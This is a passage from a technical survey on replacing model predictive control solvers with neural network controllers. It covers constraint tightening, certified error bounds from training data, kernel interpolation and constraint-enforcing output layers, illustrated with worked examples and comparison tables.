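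A directed search finds failures but does not by itself measure how often they occur. Uesato and colleagues estimate the failure rate by averaging over the sampled states, weighting each failure by $p(x)/s(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the density of starting states in operation and $s(x)$ is the density used in the search. This estimate is unbiased for any $s$ that can sample every failing state.

Suppose we test the scalar example on 50 random initial states from the outer 2% of the feasible set and 50 from the rest. About half of the outer states fail and none of the others do, so the estimated failure rate is $0.02 \times 0.5 = 1\%$, which matches the true rate. The typical error of this estimate is 0.14 percentage points. With 100 uniform draws from the whole set, it would be 1 percentage point, and reducing it to 0.14 would take about 5,000 draws.

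The method of Uesato and colleagues assumes, however, that the finished controller fails in similar situations to its weaker predecessors. If training has removed the old failures and left a new kind, the predicted risk will be high in the wrong states, and the search may miss the failures that remain. A search that finds no failures also doesn't provide a confidence bound like that of a clean random test.

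Search is also useful during training. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train a controller together with a second network that serves as the value function and whose output must decrease along every trajectory. They search for the states that violate this condition most, add them to the training data and retrain. The condition can be checked at a single state, so the search doesn't have to simulate whole runs. At the end, a solver for logical formulas checks whether any counterexample remains in a bounded region outside a small ball around the target, and a separate calculation covers the ball. If both succeed, no state in the region violates the condition, which random tests could not prove, however many were run.

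## Can the solver be designed to leave room for the network's errors?

A designer can leave room for the network's errors by making the solver more cautious before the network learns to copy it. If the network's control input may be off by up to 0.01, the solver should plan far enough from every limit that an error of this size doesn't cause a violation. Hertneck and colleagues built their reactor controller this way and checked the size of the errors with a statistical test. Alsmeier and colleagues replace the test with an error bound that is meant to hold at every state.

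### From an input error to a push on the state

Let $\kappa(x)$ be the solver's input, and suppose that the network's input is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from it. The system then behaves as if the solver were in charge and something disturbed its input:

$$x^+ = f(x, \kappa(x) + e), \qquad \|e\| \le \varepsilon .$$

Methods for designing MPC against disturbances are well established, but most of them assume that the disturbance acts on the state. The conversion takes one step. If the next state changes by at most $L_u$ times a change in the input, then

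$$x^+ = f(x,\kappa(x)) + w, \qquad \|w\| \le L_u\,\varepsilon .$$

In the reactor of Alsmeier and colleagues, $L_u$ is 0.05, so an error of 0.05 mol/L in the feed concentration shifts the state by at most 0.0025 mol/L in one half-minute step. Outside disturbances shift the state in the same way, and Alsmeier and colleagues allow another 0.001 mol/L for them, for a total of 0.0035 mol/L.

### How much room each step needs

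Such pushes add up as in Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa's formula for two controllers drifting apart. The inputs in a plan are fixed, so the growth factor per step is simply $L_x$, and after $n$ steps the predicted and the actual state differ by at most

$$r_n = L_u\varepsilon\,(1 + L_x + \dots + L_x^{n-1}) = \frac{L_x^n - 1}{L_x - 1}\,L_u\,\varepsilon .$$

(For $L_x = 1$ this is $n L_u \varepsilon$.) In constraint tightening, the designer sets up the solver to keep every planned input at least $\varepsilon$ inside the input limits and the state predicted $n$ steps ahead at least $r_n$ inside the state limits. The current state needs no margin, since $r_0 = 0$, and the margins increase along the horizon.

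With these margins, the shifted-plan argument works again even though the system misses its predicted state:

1. The solver's plan predicts $x_1^*$, but the system arrives at $x_1^* + w$.
2. The leftover inputs, applied from there, lead to states that differ from the old prediction by at most $L_x^n L_u\varepsilon$ after $n$ more steps.
3. A state that was $n+1$ steps ahead in the old plan is only $n$ steps ahead in the new one, so its required margin drops from $r_{n+1}$ to $r_n$. The difference is exactly $L_x^n L_u \varepsilon$, which covers the deviation.
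4. The leftover plan may end up to $L_x^{N-1}L_u\varepsilon$ outside the terminal set. The designer therefore surrounds the terminal set with a larger one, from which the terminal controller gets back into the terminal set in a single step.

The resulting theorem, which Alsmeier and colleagues take from earlier work on robust MPC, covers any controller whose inputs all stay within $\varepsilon$ of the solver's, whether the errors come from a network, a lookup table or a worn valve. If the tightened problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later state, and the system never violates the actual constraints. The state also settles into a region around the target whose size depends on the size of the errors. The growing margins ensure that the next state is feasible for the tightened problem, which the one-step result of Yu and colleagues left open.

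### The scalar example with room for errors

Take $x^+ = 2x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$ and an error bound of 0.01. The solver may now use only $|u| \le 0.99$. At a positive state, the worst case is that the solver pushes back with $-0.99$ and the error weakens this to $-0.98$. A state $c$ then stays at or below $c$ only if

$$2c - 0.98 \le c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c \le 0.98 .$$

The feasible set shrinks from $|x| \le 1$ to $|x| \le 0.98$, which excludes 2% of the starting states. But from any remaining state, every controller within 0.01 of the tightened solver is guaranteed to keep the system in the smaller set forever.

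Clipping the network's output at the real limit of $\pm 1$ avoids half of that loss here. The solver can then use the whole input range, because clipping never moves an output further from an input that respects the limit. The condition becomes $2c - 0.99 \le c$, and the feasible set is $|x| \le 0.99$.

The length of the horizon is a more serious problem. Because $L_x$ is 2, the margins for the first five predicted states are 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.15 and 0.31. To leave room for the last deviation, the terminal set has to shrink to $|x| \le 0.99 - 0.01 \cdot 2^N$. The bound is 0.97 for a horizon of one step, 0.67 for five and 0.35 for six. For seven steps it is negative, so the terminal set is empty.

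### Keeping the margins from growing

Hertneck and colleagues could not use margins that grow like this, because their reactor controller plans 180 steps ahead. A growth factor of 1.65 per step, for instance, compounds to about $10^{39}$ over 180 steps. They report that an older design based on Lipschitz constants would have tolerated an input error of at most $10^{-41}$, an accuracy no network could learn to achieve.

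They assume instead that some feedback exists which pulls neighbouring trajectories together, so that the distance between them, suitably measured, shrinks by a factor $\sqrt\rho < 1$ per step. The shifted plan may use this feedback to work off the deviation. Every limit then moves inwards at step $k$ by the fraction

$$m_k = m_1\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,k}}{1-\sqrt\rho},$$

which levels off however long the horizon is. With their values, $m_1 = 0.0022$ and $\rho = 0.9913$, the limits shrink by about 27% at the end of the 180 steps and could never shrink by more than about 50%. The feedback appears only in the proof, where it shows that a suitable plan exists. The running controller doesn't use it.

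In the scalar example, a feedback of $-2$ times the deviation removes the deviation in one step, so the state margin is 0.01 at every later step. The input margin rises from 0.01 to 0.03 after the first step because the feedback also uses some of the input. The feasible set is still $|x| \le 0.98$, but it now holds for any horizon.

Alsmeier and colleagues keep the growing margins but use a shorter horizon. Their reactor has $L_x = 1.11$ and a horizon of ten steps. Its largest state margin is 0.05 mol/L at each end of a 0.4 mol/L range, which removes a quarter of the range. Their second example is a drone that moves up and down, whose state is its altitude and vertical speed. It has $L_x = 1.05$, an allowed thrust error of 3 N and a horizon of 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. The last margin is about 9.4 at each end, which removes about 31% of the 60 m altitude range and 37% of the 50 m/s speed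 range. With a horizon of 38 steps, the target altitude of 25 m would lie outside the tightened limits.

Much of this loss comes from using the Lipschitz constant, not from the drone's dynamics. The model is almost linear, so the actual worst case is easy to calculate. A constant thrust error of 3 N changes the speed of the 1 kg drone by 0.15 m/s per step. After 29 steps, the speed is off by at most 4.4 m/s and the altitude by 3.0 m. Margins of that size would remove only about 17% of the speed range and 10% of the altitude range. The formula is much more pessimistic because it assumes every error grows at the fastest possible rate and applies one number to both metres and metres per second.

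Wang and colleagues warn that tightening can make the controller too cautious and reduce its performance. The published results don't show how much performance is lost, because Alsmeier and colleagues compare their network with the tightened solver, not with one that uses the full limits. For comparison, a 6 m safety margin in height reduced the thrust of Karg and colleagues' kite by 2.3%.

### From the training points to every state

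All of this depends on the error bound $\varepsilon$ holding wherever the system goes. Random testing can show only that the bound probably holds from most starting states. Alsmeier and colleagues instead derive the bound from the training data. The error at an untested state can't be much larger than at a nearby training point if neither the solver's input nor the network's changes too quickly between the two.

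Let $x^*$ be a training point near $x$, and write $\kappa_{NN}$ for the network. Going from the solver's input at $x$ to the network's input at $x$ by way of $x^*$ takes three steps, and by the triangle inequality the direct distance is at most their sum:

$$\|\kappa(x) - \kappa_{NN}(x)\| \le \|\kappa(x) - \kappa(x^*)\| + \|\kappa(x^*) - \kappa_{NN}(x^*)\| + \|\kappa_{NN}(x^*) - \kappa_{NN}(x)\| .$$

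The middle term is the error at a training point, which one can compute for every point in the data. Let $\varepsilon_D$ be an upper limit on it. The outer terms are at most $L_{MPC}\|x-x^*\|$ and $L_{NN}\|x-x^*\|$, where the two factors are Lipschitz constants of the MPC law and of the network. The total stays below $\varepsilon$ if every state has a training point within

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon_D}{L_{MPC} + L_{NN}} .$$

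The designer chooses $\varepsilon$, computes the covering radius $\delta$, and adds training points until every feasible state is within $\delta$ of one.

In the scalar example, suppose the solver's law and the network both have a Lipschitz constant of 2 and the training error is a fifth of $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the covering radius is 0.002. Each training point covers an interval of length 0.004, so 490 points cover the feasible set. The next table repeats the calculation for other error bounds, with the growing margins. Its last column gives the number of points in a grid with four state variables and the same number of points per variable.

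| Error bound | Largest feasible state | Longest horizon | Training points | Grid with four state variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 | 40 | 2.6 million |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 6 | 490 | 58 billion |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 9 | 4,990 | 620 trillion |

A larger error bound $\varepsilon$ reduces the amount of training data needed but also shrinks the set of feasible states. The designer has to choose $\varepsilon$ before generating any data, because changing it changes the solver's margins and may therefore change its answers at the existing training points.

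### The reactor and the drone

For the reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues went through these steps:

1. They allowed a total error of 0.05, a tenth of the input range, and designed the tightened solver for it.
2. They ran the solver on a grid of 194,481 states. After they had removed the infeasible ones, 60,626 were left as an estimate of the feasible set.
3. They estimated the slope of the MPC law at 10,000 points in this set. The largest value was 3.1531.
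4. They limited the network's Lipschitz constant to 3.5. The product of the norms of the weight matrices, with a factor for each activation function, gives an upper bound on it. Whenever a training step pushed this product above 3.5, they scaled all the weight matrices down.
5. They allowed an error of 0.01 at the training points. This gives $\delta = (0.05 - 0.01)/(3.1531 + 3.5) = 0.0060$.
6. They covered the estimated set with 6,417,883 points, ran the solver at each, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on the answers.

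The largest error at any training point was 0.0014, below the 0.01 they had allowed. They then ran the network and the solver from the same 100 new starting states for 160 steps each, with the same disturbances. These states included points near the outermost feasible values of all four concentrations. Neither controller broke a limit, and the network was 35 times faster on average. The network's largest error over the 16,000 steps was 0.00086.

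That is 58 times smaller than the error the solver had left room for. The certified bound remains much larger because most of it comes from the covering radius. With the achieved training error, the bound is $0.0014 + 6.65 \times 0.0060 = 0.041$, still 48 times the largest observed error. To certify an error of 0.01 with the same network, the designer would need a covering radius of 0.0013 and about 3 billion solver calls. At the solver's average speed in the test, that would take about two years on one processor thread.

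The drone network fits much less closely. After a first round of training on 20,814 points, its error was about 2 N, so Alsmeier and colleagues set $\varepsilon_D = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 3$. This left only 1 N to allow for error between training points. With Lipschitz constants of 20 and 25, the covering radius was 0.022, which required 1,231,052 points. A network that fitted the training points to within 0.2 N would have allowed a radius 2.8 times as large and needed only about an eighth of the data. The drone still violated no constraints in 100 runs, and the largest error was 1.35 N.

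### How much of the certificate is proved?

The title of the paper calls the approximation "certified", and the theorem is indeed a proof. It has an advantage that no number of random runs can match: it doesn't depend on how the starting states are distributed. But it is conditional, and for the reactor its conditions rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Condition | Value for the reactor | Evidence |
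|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of the network | at most 3.4999 | proved from the weights |
| Error at the training points | at most 0.0014 | computed at all 6.4 million |
| Lipschitz constant of the MPC law | 3.1531 | largest of 10,000 estimates |
| Lipschitz constants of the dynamics | 1.11 and 0.05 | numerical estimate |
| Feasible set | 60,626 grid points | grid with a spacing of 0.02 mol/L |
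| Training point in the same regular region | for every state | assumed |

The largest slope in a sample can be lower than the true maximum, just as the largest violation in a test can be. Alsmeier and colleagues used the sampled value, 3.1531, without a safety factor. Their network fitted the training data better than it had to, so the bound of 0.05 would still hold for a true slope of up to about 4.6. If the control law is steeper than that somewhere between the sampled points, the certificate fails there. For linear MPC, one can calculate the maximum slope instead of estimating it from samples.

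If the control law jumps, it has no Lipschitz constant. The law for the earlier vehicle, which steers left or right around an obstacle depending on the sign of its offset $y$ between $-1$ and 1, jumps at $y = 0$. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated slopes by comparing the control inputs the solver computed at $10^{-4}$ to either side of a point. With 10,000 random points, this method would miss the jump about 37% of the time and give a slope of zero.

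To allow for jumps, the theorem requires each state to have a training point that is within $\delta$ and in the same regular region, a neighbourhood in which the same constraints are active and the solver's answer varies smoothly. A training point just across the jump is nearby but has the opposite answer. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that covering the set doesn't guarantee a point in the right region, since the regions can have any shape. They leave the covering radius as a parameter to tune. Where the law only has a kink, a training point on the other side does no harm as long as the slope bound holds on both sides. The same-region requirement therefore matters most for nonconvex problems, in which the solver can switch between different plans. For those problems, the theorem also assumes that the solver keeps to one family of solutions as the state changes.

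The estimate of the feasible set is also uncertain, because its grid has a spacing of 0.02 mol/L, more than three times the covering radius. It can therefore misplace the edge of the set, where a guarantee matters most. All 16,000 states in the test stayed inside the estimated set, which is reassuring, but this evidence also comes from sampling.

The condition on the terminal set may be hard to meet for this reactor. The terminal controller has to bring the system from the surrounding set back into the terminal set in one step, but near the target the reactor's slowest deviation shrinks by only about 5% in half a minute. The surrounding set can therefore be only slightly larger than the terminal set. Alsmeier and colleagues do not report its size.

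Even if every condition held, the method would be limited to systems with few state variables. The number of training points grows like $(R/\delta)^n$, where $n$ is the number of state variables, $R$ is the width of the set, and $\delta$ is the covering radius. Halving $\delta$ takes 16 times as many solver calls with four state variables and 4,096 times as many with twelve.

### Making the data go further

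*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier version of the method. It uses the same triangle argument but assumes that the MPC law has a single Lipschitz constant everywhere, which simplifies the theorem and rules out jumps in the law. The 2026 version needs this assumption only within each regular region, but it also requires the condition that is hard to check.

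The 2025 paper also describes a way to use less training data. Differentiating the conditions that an optimal plan satisfies shows how the solver's input changes with the state at each training point. The training loss then penalises errors in both the input and this derivative, as well as large weights. A smaller training error and a smaller Lipschitz constant of the network both increase the covering radius. In a test on a simulated pendulum with 350 grid points, the network trained this way had a clearly smaller maximum error than one trained on the inputs alone. But the denominator of the covering radius also contains the Lipschitz constant of the MPC law, which no change to the training can reduce.

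Kernel interpolation avoids the network. It predicts the input at a new state as a weighted combination of stored solver answers, with weights that depend on the distances to the stored states. For such predictions there is a ready-made error bound,

$$|\kappa(x) - h(x)| \le P(x)\,\Gamma ,$$

where $h$ is the interpolated controller. $P(x)$ depends only on where the stored states lie and is zero at each of them. $\Gamma$ is an upper bound on a norm that measures how strongly the law varies. Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, divide the state space into cubes and keep subdividing wherever the bound is still too large. The stored states are therefore dense where the law is complicated and sparse where it is nearly constant, whereas Alsmeier and colleagues use the same radius everywhere.

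They applied this to the reactor of Hertneck and colleagues, with the same tightened solver and the same tolerance of 0.0051:

| | Network with statistical test | Kernel interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Solver answers used for the approximation | 1.6 million | 1.56 million |
| Offline time | 500 hours | 10.3 hours |
| Time per input | 3 ms | 0.044 ms |

The times come from different computers, and the 500 hours include the statistical test. The kernel controller's largest error on 90,000 evenly spaced states was 0.0025, about half the tolerance, so its bound is much less conservative than the four-state reactor's.

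Its weak point is $\Gamma$. As Tokmak and colleagues point out, nobody can bound the norm of an unknown function from finitely many samples. They estimate it by extrapolating from a coarse grid and a finer one, and say the estimate may occasionally be too low. The estimate has the same role as the sampled slope in the neural version. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In their second example, a medical plasma device with three state variables, they dropped the fixed error bound and looked for the best approximation that fits into a limited memory. The controller kept within all limits in the run they show and was about 5,000 times faster than the solver, but the guarantee doesn't apply without a prescribed error bound.

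Two related methods settle for a probabilistic guarantee instead of an error bound that holds at every state. *Learning a Gaussian Process Approximation of a Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Rose, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) combines a robust solver with Gaussian process regression, a close relative of kernel interpolation, and uses random samples to show that the error stays within bounds with high probability. *Safe and High-Performance Learning of Model Predictive Control using Kernel-Based Interpolation* (Rose, Schaub and Findeisen, 2024) approximates the control law only on states that the system can reach from a small set of starting states. The method adds training points where the controller does worst and checks by simulation whether the reachable states stay within the limits. This avoids having to prove that the solver is robust, and it may help with larger systems,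 because the reachable states can be a tiny part of the feasible set. However, the method guarantees nothing if a disturbance pushes the system out of that part.

### Reusing a stored input

The method in *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (Castellano, Pan and Mallada, 2025) does not need a Lipschitz constant for the MPC law. It solves a problem with state limits tightened by $\varepsilon$ (here a distance in the state, not an input error) and stores each state $x_i$ with its optimal input and cost $J_i$. The controller then applies the stored input with the smallest $J_i + \lambda\|x - x_i\|$, which favors entries with low cost and states close to the current state $x$.

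The stored input takes the system from $x_i$ to a state at least $\varepsilon$ inside the limits. From a state $x$ within $\varepsilon/L_x$ of $x_i$, the same input leads to a state at most $\varepsilon$ away from that one, which is therefore also within the limits. This argument uses only the dynamics. For the vehicle in front of the obstacle, it doesn't matter whether a neighbouring entry steers left or right, because either input is safe when the vehicle is close enough to the entry's stored state. However, the weight $\lambda$ must be large enough to stop the controller from picking an entry that has a low objective value but is too far away.

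The margin doesn't grow along the horizon either, but this relies on the strong assumption that from every state within the limits, the system can get at least $\varepsilon$ inside them in one step. The scalar example with its limit of 1.5 violates this assumption, since no input can keep the system within the limit indefinitely once $|x|$ exceeds 1. If the designer sets the limit at 0.98, full braking takes the system from 0.98 to 0.96. This gives $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and a radius of 0.01, so 98 stored solutions cover the whole set. However, choosing such a limit requires knowing from which states the system can still be kept within limits, which is hard to determine for most nonlinear systems.

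Castellano and colleagues also bound the extra cost of their controller if $\gamma L_x < 1$ also holds, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor applied to the cost at each later step. In the scalar example, each step's cost would have to count less than half as much as the previous step's. In their experiments, the lookup was between 100 and 1,000 times faster than online MPC, with a modest increase in cost. A new solution can be used as soon as it is added to the table, whereas a network would need retraining and a new check of its error bound.

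## Can the network's output be forced to satisfy the constraints?

In the scalar example at $x = 0.995$, a network that outputs $-0.98$ sends the system out of the feasible set permanently, although any input between $-1$ and $-0.99$ would have kept it inside. Moving the output to $-0.99$ fixes this and takes one comparison. Correcting a whole plan is harder, because changing one input shifts every later state. Methods range from a penalty during training, which only discourages violations, to a last layer that moves each output into the permitted set.

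### Penalties

*Diffusion-based learning framework for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Weighted Bootstrapped Refinement* (2025) gives a typical training loss, for a plan $y$ with cost $F(y)$, inequality constraints $g(y) \le 0$ and equality constraints $h(y) = 0$:

$$F(y) + \lambda_g\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(g(y))\|^2 + \lambda_h\,\|h(y)\|^2 ,$$

with both weights set to 5. Suppose the cost is $(u-2)^2$ and the limit is $u \le 1$. The best permitted input is 1, but the minimum of the loss lies at

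$$u = 1 + \frac{1}{1+\lambda_g}.$$

That is 1.17 for a weight of 5 and 1.001 for a weight of 999, so even a perfectly trained network breaks the limit wherever the unconstrained optimum exceeds it. Other forms of penalty have different problems. Grontas and colleagues point out that a linear problem may have no solution once a penalty replaces its constraints. For instance, with the cost $-2u$ and a penalty equal to the excess over 1, the loss keeps falling as $u$ grows.

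### DC3: completion and gradient correction

*DC3* (2021), by Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, treats equality and inequality constraints differently. The network outputs only part of the solution, and a completion step computes the rest from the equality constraints. In an MPC problem, the network would naturally output the control inputs, and the completion step would use the model to compute the states. The plan then follows the model's dynamics automatically, as DC3's plans did in the unicycle test.

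A correction step then deals with the inequalities. As *SOMTP* (2024) writes it out for trajectory planning, the inputs $p$ move a small distance downhill on the squared violation,

$$p \leftarrow p - \gamma\,\nabla_p \|\mathrm{ReLU}(g)\|^2 ,$$

and the states move with them. DC3 repeats this a fixed number of times. Convergence is guaranteed for linear constraints. For nonlinear ones, *DC3* relies on the network's output being nearly feasible already, because the network trained with a penalty.

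The step size $\gamma$ can be very hard to choose for a plan. In a ten-step plan for the scalar example, the last state is $x_{10} = 1024x + 512u_0 + 256u_1 + \dots + u_9$. If it exceeds its limit by $v$, one correction step changes the excess to $(1 - 2\gamma \cdot 349{,}525)\,v$, where 349,525 is the sum of the squared coefficients of the inputs. Any $\gamma$ above $1/349{,}525$ makes the violation grow. Half that value removes the violation in one step, but a violation of an input limit then takes about 242,000 steps to shrink by half. Grontas and colleagues had a similar problem with DC3 on problems with 1,000 variables. It diverged in training with its default settings and learned only after they reduced the step size to $10^{-8}$.

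### Exact projection for linear and convex constraints

Linear constraints $b^l \le Ay \le b^u$ allow a correction in one formula. HardNet, a layer by Min and Azizan, computes

$$y' = y - A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}\, r(y),$$

where $r$ is the constraint residual. Multiplying by $A$ gives $Ay' = Ay - r(y)$, so every broken constraint lands exactly on its bound and every satisfied one keeps its value.

The method works only if $AA^\top$ is invertible, which means the constraints must be linearly independent. So there can't be more constraints than output variables, counting an upper and a lower bound on the same quantity as one. If a network outputs ten control inputs and each has limits, those limits already make ten constraints, so none can be added for the states.

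CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues, removes this restriction. For each subset of the constraints it considers, its layer finds a point where they all hold with equality. It then discards the points that break some other constraint and returns the nearest one left. The guarantee is exact for any number of linear constraints, but the number of subsets grows rapidly, reaching 1.2 billion for ten inputs with 40 one-sided limits. The method therefore suits a network that outputs only the first input much better than one that outputs a plan.

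ΠNet, by Grontas and colleagues, projects onto any convex set by iteration. It adds a variable for the value of each constraint, which lets it work with two sets that are easy to project onto, an affine set where all the equalities hold and a box that contains the bounds. The layer alternates between projections onto the two sets and converges to the nearest feasible point. After a finite number of rounds, the equalities hold exactly and the inequalities approximately, so with linear dynamics the plan follows the model. Grontas and colleagues planned motions for fleets of vehicles over up to 750 steps, with about 9,000 variables and constraints. They left out collision avoidance because the space around another vehicle is not convex.

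All of these layers are active during training, so the network can learn raw outputs whose corrected versions perform well on the control objective. The feasible plan nearest to a raw output does not necessarily perform well, and Grontas and colleagues warn that adding the layer only after training may give worse solutions.

### HardNet++: repeated linearisation

For nonlinear constraints $b^l \le c(y) \le b^u$, Goertzen and colleagues replace the constraints by their linear approximation at the current plan $y_k$, correct the plan, and repeat:

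$$y_{k+1} = y_k - J_k^\top \left(J_k J_k^\top + \varepsilon I\right)^{-1} r(y_k), \qquad \varepsilon > 0 .$$

The matrix $J_k$ contains the derivative of each constraint with respect to each output variable. The layer has to recompute it at every iteration because the constraints are curved. The step $d = y_{k+1} - y_k$ is the one that minimises

$$\|r(y_k) + J_k d\|^2 + \varepsilon \|d\|^2 ,$$

so it tries to cancel the residuals without moving far.

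$J_k$ also has a row for each satisfied constraint, whose residual is zero, so the step calculation penalizes changes in the values of those constraints. The standard Levenberg–Marquardt method drops these rows and can violate a constraint that was previously satisfied.

The damping term $\varepsilon I$ makes the matrix invertible however many constraints there are, and it keeps the steps short enough for the linear approximation to be reasonable. It also lets the correction slightly change the values of satisfied constraints. Without damping, the correction can only move parallel to the boundaries of those constraints, and if the boundaries are curved, it may never reach the feasible set.

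The convergence theorem concerns the violation energy $V(y) = \tfrac12\|r(y)\|^2$. When a feasible plan exists, it assumes that:

- the gradient of $V$ changes by at most $L$ times a change in $y$;
- $\tfrac12\|\nabla V(y)\|^2 \ge \mu V(y)$ for some $\mu > 0$, so $V$ is never flat while a violation remains;
- the constraints are differentiable with Lipschitz constant $G$;
- the damping is large enough, $\varepsilon > L/2$.

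Then

$$V(y_k) \le (1 - 2\mu c_\varepsilon)^k\, V(y_0),$$

where $c_\varepsilon$ is the smaller of the two values that $t - \tfrac{L}{2}t^2$ takes at $t = 1/\varepsilon$ and at $t = 1/(\varepsilon + G^2)$.

In the scalar example at $x = 0.995$, with only the condition $u \le -0.99$, all three constants are 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the theorem guarantees that $V$ falls to at most a quarter of its previous value at each iteration, so the residual at least halves. Starting from $u = -0.98$, the update halves the residual exactly, from 0.01 to 0.005 to 0.0025, and after ten iterations it is about 0.00001.

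The violation never reaches zero in a finite number of iterations, because each one removes only a fraction of it. Here, the next state always ends up slightly above 1. With curved constraints, the error of the linear approximation adds to the violation. In the unicycle test, residuals of up to 0.058 remained after 500 iterations.

A simple remedy for inequalities is to aim slightly inside the limit. If the layer uses the target $u \le -0.991$, four iterations bring the input within the real limit. This doesn't work for equalities, which have no inside, or at $x = 1$, where only one input is permitted.

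The assumptions are also harder to meet than they look. The unicycle has to stay outside an ellipse, $0.51x^2 + 0.91y^2 \ge 1$. The derivative of the left-hand side is zero at the centre of the ellipse. If a planned position lies there and the plan satisfies the other constraints, the update doesn't move it, so the second assumption fails. The damping condition also fails, at least if the layer uses the constraints as the paper writes them. Each position equation contains two successive positions with coefficients 1 and $-1$, which makes $L$ at least 2 and requires $\varepsilon > 1$. Goertzen and colleagues used 0.3. Smaller damping permits longer steps and often works better in practice, but the theorem then doesn't cover the experiment.

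### Fewer constraints per step

Keeping the satisfied constraints in $J_k$ slows the correction. If the scalar example also includes the input limit $|u| \le 1$, the residual shrinks by a third per iteration instead of by half, and is 0.00017 after ten iterations.

Goertzen, Bae and Azizan (2026), in *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening*, therefore drop inequalities that are far from their bounds and keep those that are close or broken. Under the same assumptions, the same decay rate holds. They tested this on a power grid with 118 nodes, where a network has to choose 344 values subject to 835 constraints:

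| Version | Iterations | Average cost relative to IPOPT | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 100 | −2.94% | 7.5 ms |
| All constraints | 500 | +0.20% | 34.4 ms |
| Only broken inequalities | 500 | +2.11% | 33.4 ms |
| Broken and nearby flow limits | 100 | +0.18% | 6.1 ms |

The top row's solutions are cheaper than the solver's on all 200 test problems because they still noticeably violate the constraints. In the third row, where the correction ignores satisfied limits, it pushes cheap generators away from their limits and uses expensive ones instead.

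With screening, 100 iterations give the same quality as 500 without it, but some constraint violation remains in both cases. After 500 iterations with all constraints, the largest inequality violation was still 0.026. Goertzen, Bae and Azizan acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions don't directly cover this power-flow problem. The 6.1 ms figure comes from solving 200 problems together on a graphics processor. A controller needs one plan at a time, which would probably take longer per plan.

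### A comparison on one planning task

*DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) compares several of these methods on the same task. A network must plan a 40-point path for a car among eight obstacles, subject to 200 nonlinear inequality constraints on collisions, curvature and spacing.

Their own layer uses a slack variable $s$ to turn each inequality $g \le 0$ into an equation $g + s^2 = 0$. The network predicts $s$ along with the path, so a constraint satisfied by a wide margin starts with a small residual. The layer then repeatedly linearises the equations and corrects the prediction, much like HardNet++, until the largest residual is below 0.001 or 50 iterations have passed. Convergence is proved only when the starting point is close to a solution, so they first train with penalties and switch the layer on later. ENFORCE, in the table below, is an earlier layer that also linearises repeatedly.

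| Method | Paths without a collision | Time per path |
|---|---|---|
| Solver (IPOPT) | 82.35% | 1.53 s |
| Plain imitation of the solver | 36.32% | 0.0002 s |
| Imitation with a penalty | 72.66% | 0.0002 s |
| DC3, 50 steps | 82.84% | 0.101 s |
| DC3, 100 steps | 86.44% | 0.203 s |
| ENFORCE, 50 steps | 84.05% | 0.110 s |
| DiffSlack | 93.80% | 0.098 s |

The penalty doubled the success rate without increasing running time. The correction layers added another 10 to 21 percentage points but took about 500 to 1,000 times as long as the network alone. Part of the difference may come from the training signal, since the two imitation networks learned from the solver's paths and the others learned from a map of attractive and repulsive regions, which takes less computation to produce. In a separate comparison, however, the DiffSlack layer avoided more collisions than a penalty with either training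 signal.

DiffSlack's paths still hit an obstacle in about 1,240 of 20,000 scenarios, although every scenario has at least one feasible path. Some of the colliding paths may have met the layer's constraints, because the layer represents the car as three circles while the test checks its exact rectangle.

### Repairing the tank plans

Wang, Margellos and Cannon correct plans after training, by solving a short series of convex problems. Write $X(\mathbf u)$ for the states that the model predicts under the inputs $\mathbf u$, and $D(\mathbf u)$ for the derivative of these states with respect to the inputs. Each round looks for new inputs $\mathbf v$ and states $\mathbf z$ that minimise

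$$\tfrac12\|\mathbf z - X(\mathbf u)\|^2 + \tfrac12\|\mathbf v - \mathbf u\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf z = X(\mathbf u) + D(\mathbf u)(\mathbf v - \mathbf u)$$

and to all the limits on inputs, states and the terminal state. The next round starts from $\mathbf v$, with the states recomputed by the real model.

Unlike HardNet++, this method uses a plan made of inputs alone, so the plan always follows the dynamics, and it meets every linearised constraint exactly in each round. The only violation left is the error of the linear approximation, which is proportional to the square of the step. Near a feasible plan, each round therefore reduces the distance $d$ to the feasible set to at most $K d^2$, for some constant $K$. If $K$ is 1, a distance of 0.1 falls to at most 0.01, then 0.0001, then 0.00000001. However, each round has to solve an optimisation problem instead of a system of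 linear equations.

| Coupled tanks | Network | Network with correction | Solver (SLSQP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible plans | 38.56% | 99.92% | all, by selection |
| Largest violation | 2.452 | 0.0000099 | 0.0000000018 |
| Mean time | 0.043 ms | 1.33 ms | 140 ms |

The correction repaired about 3,900 infeasible plans in at most ten rounds, though only at states the network had trained on. It takes 97% of the running time. Wang, Margellos and Cannon don't report the longest running time, which a real-time controller has to allow for.

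The supporting theorem applies only if the dynamics have continuous second derivatives and the starting plan is sufficiently close to some feasible plan at which the active constraints are independent. It gives no practical way to check whether a given network's plan is close enough.

The conditions can fail where a correction is needed most. In the scalar example at $x = 1$, the only permitted input is $-1$, which is at the input limit and takes the next state to the terminal limit. Both active constraints apply to a single number, so they can't be independent. The correction still works there because the scalar system is linear, but on a nonlinear system the linearised problem may have no solution at such a state. The tank model can also fail when the water level is low. With 0.1 cm of water in the first tank and the pump off, it predicts a level of $-0.07$ cm at the next step, and the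 step after that requires the square root of this negative number.

The correction searches for a feasible plan near the network's, but does not optimize the control objective. Proving that the system still settles at the target therefore requires a separate bound on suboptimality.

### What a feasible plan guarantees

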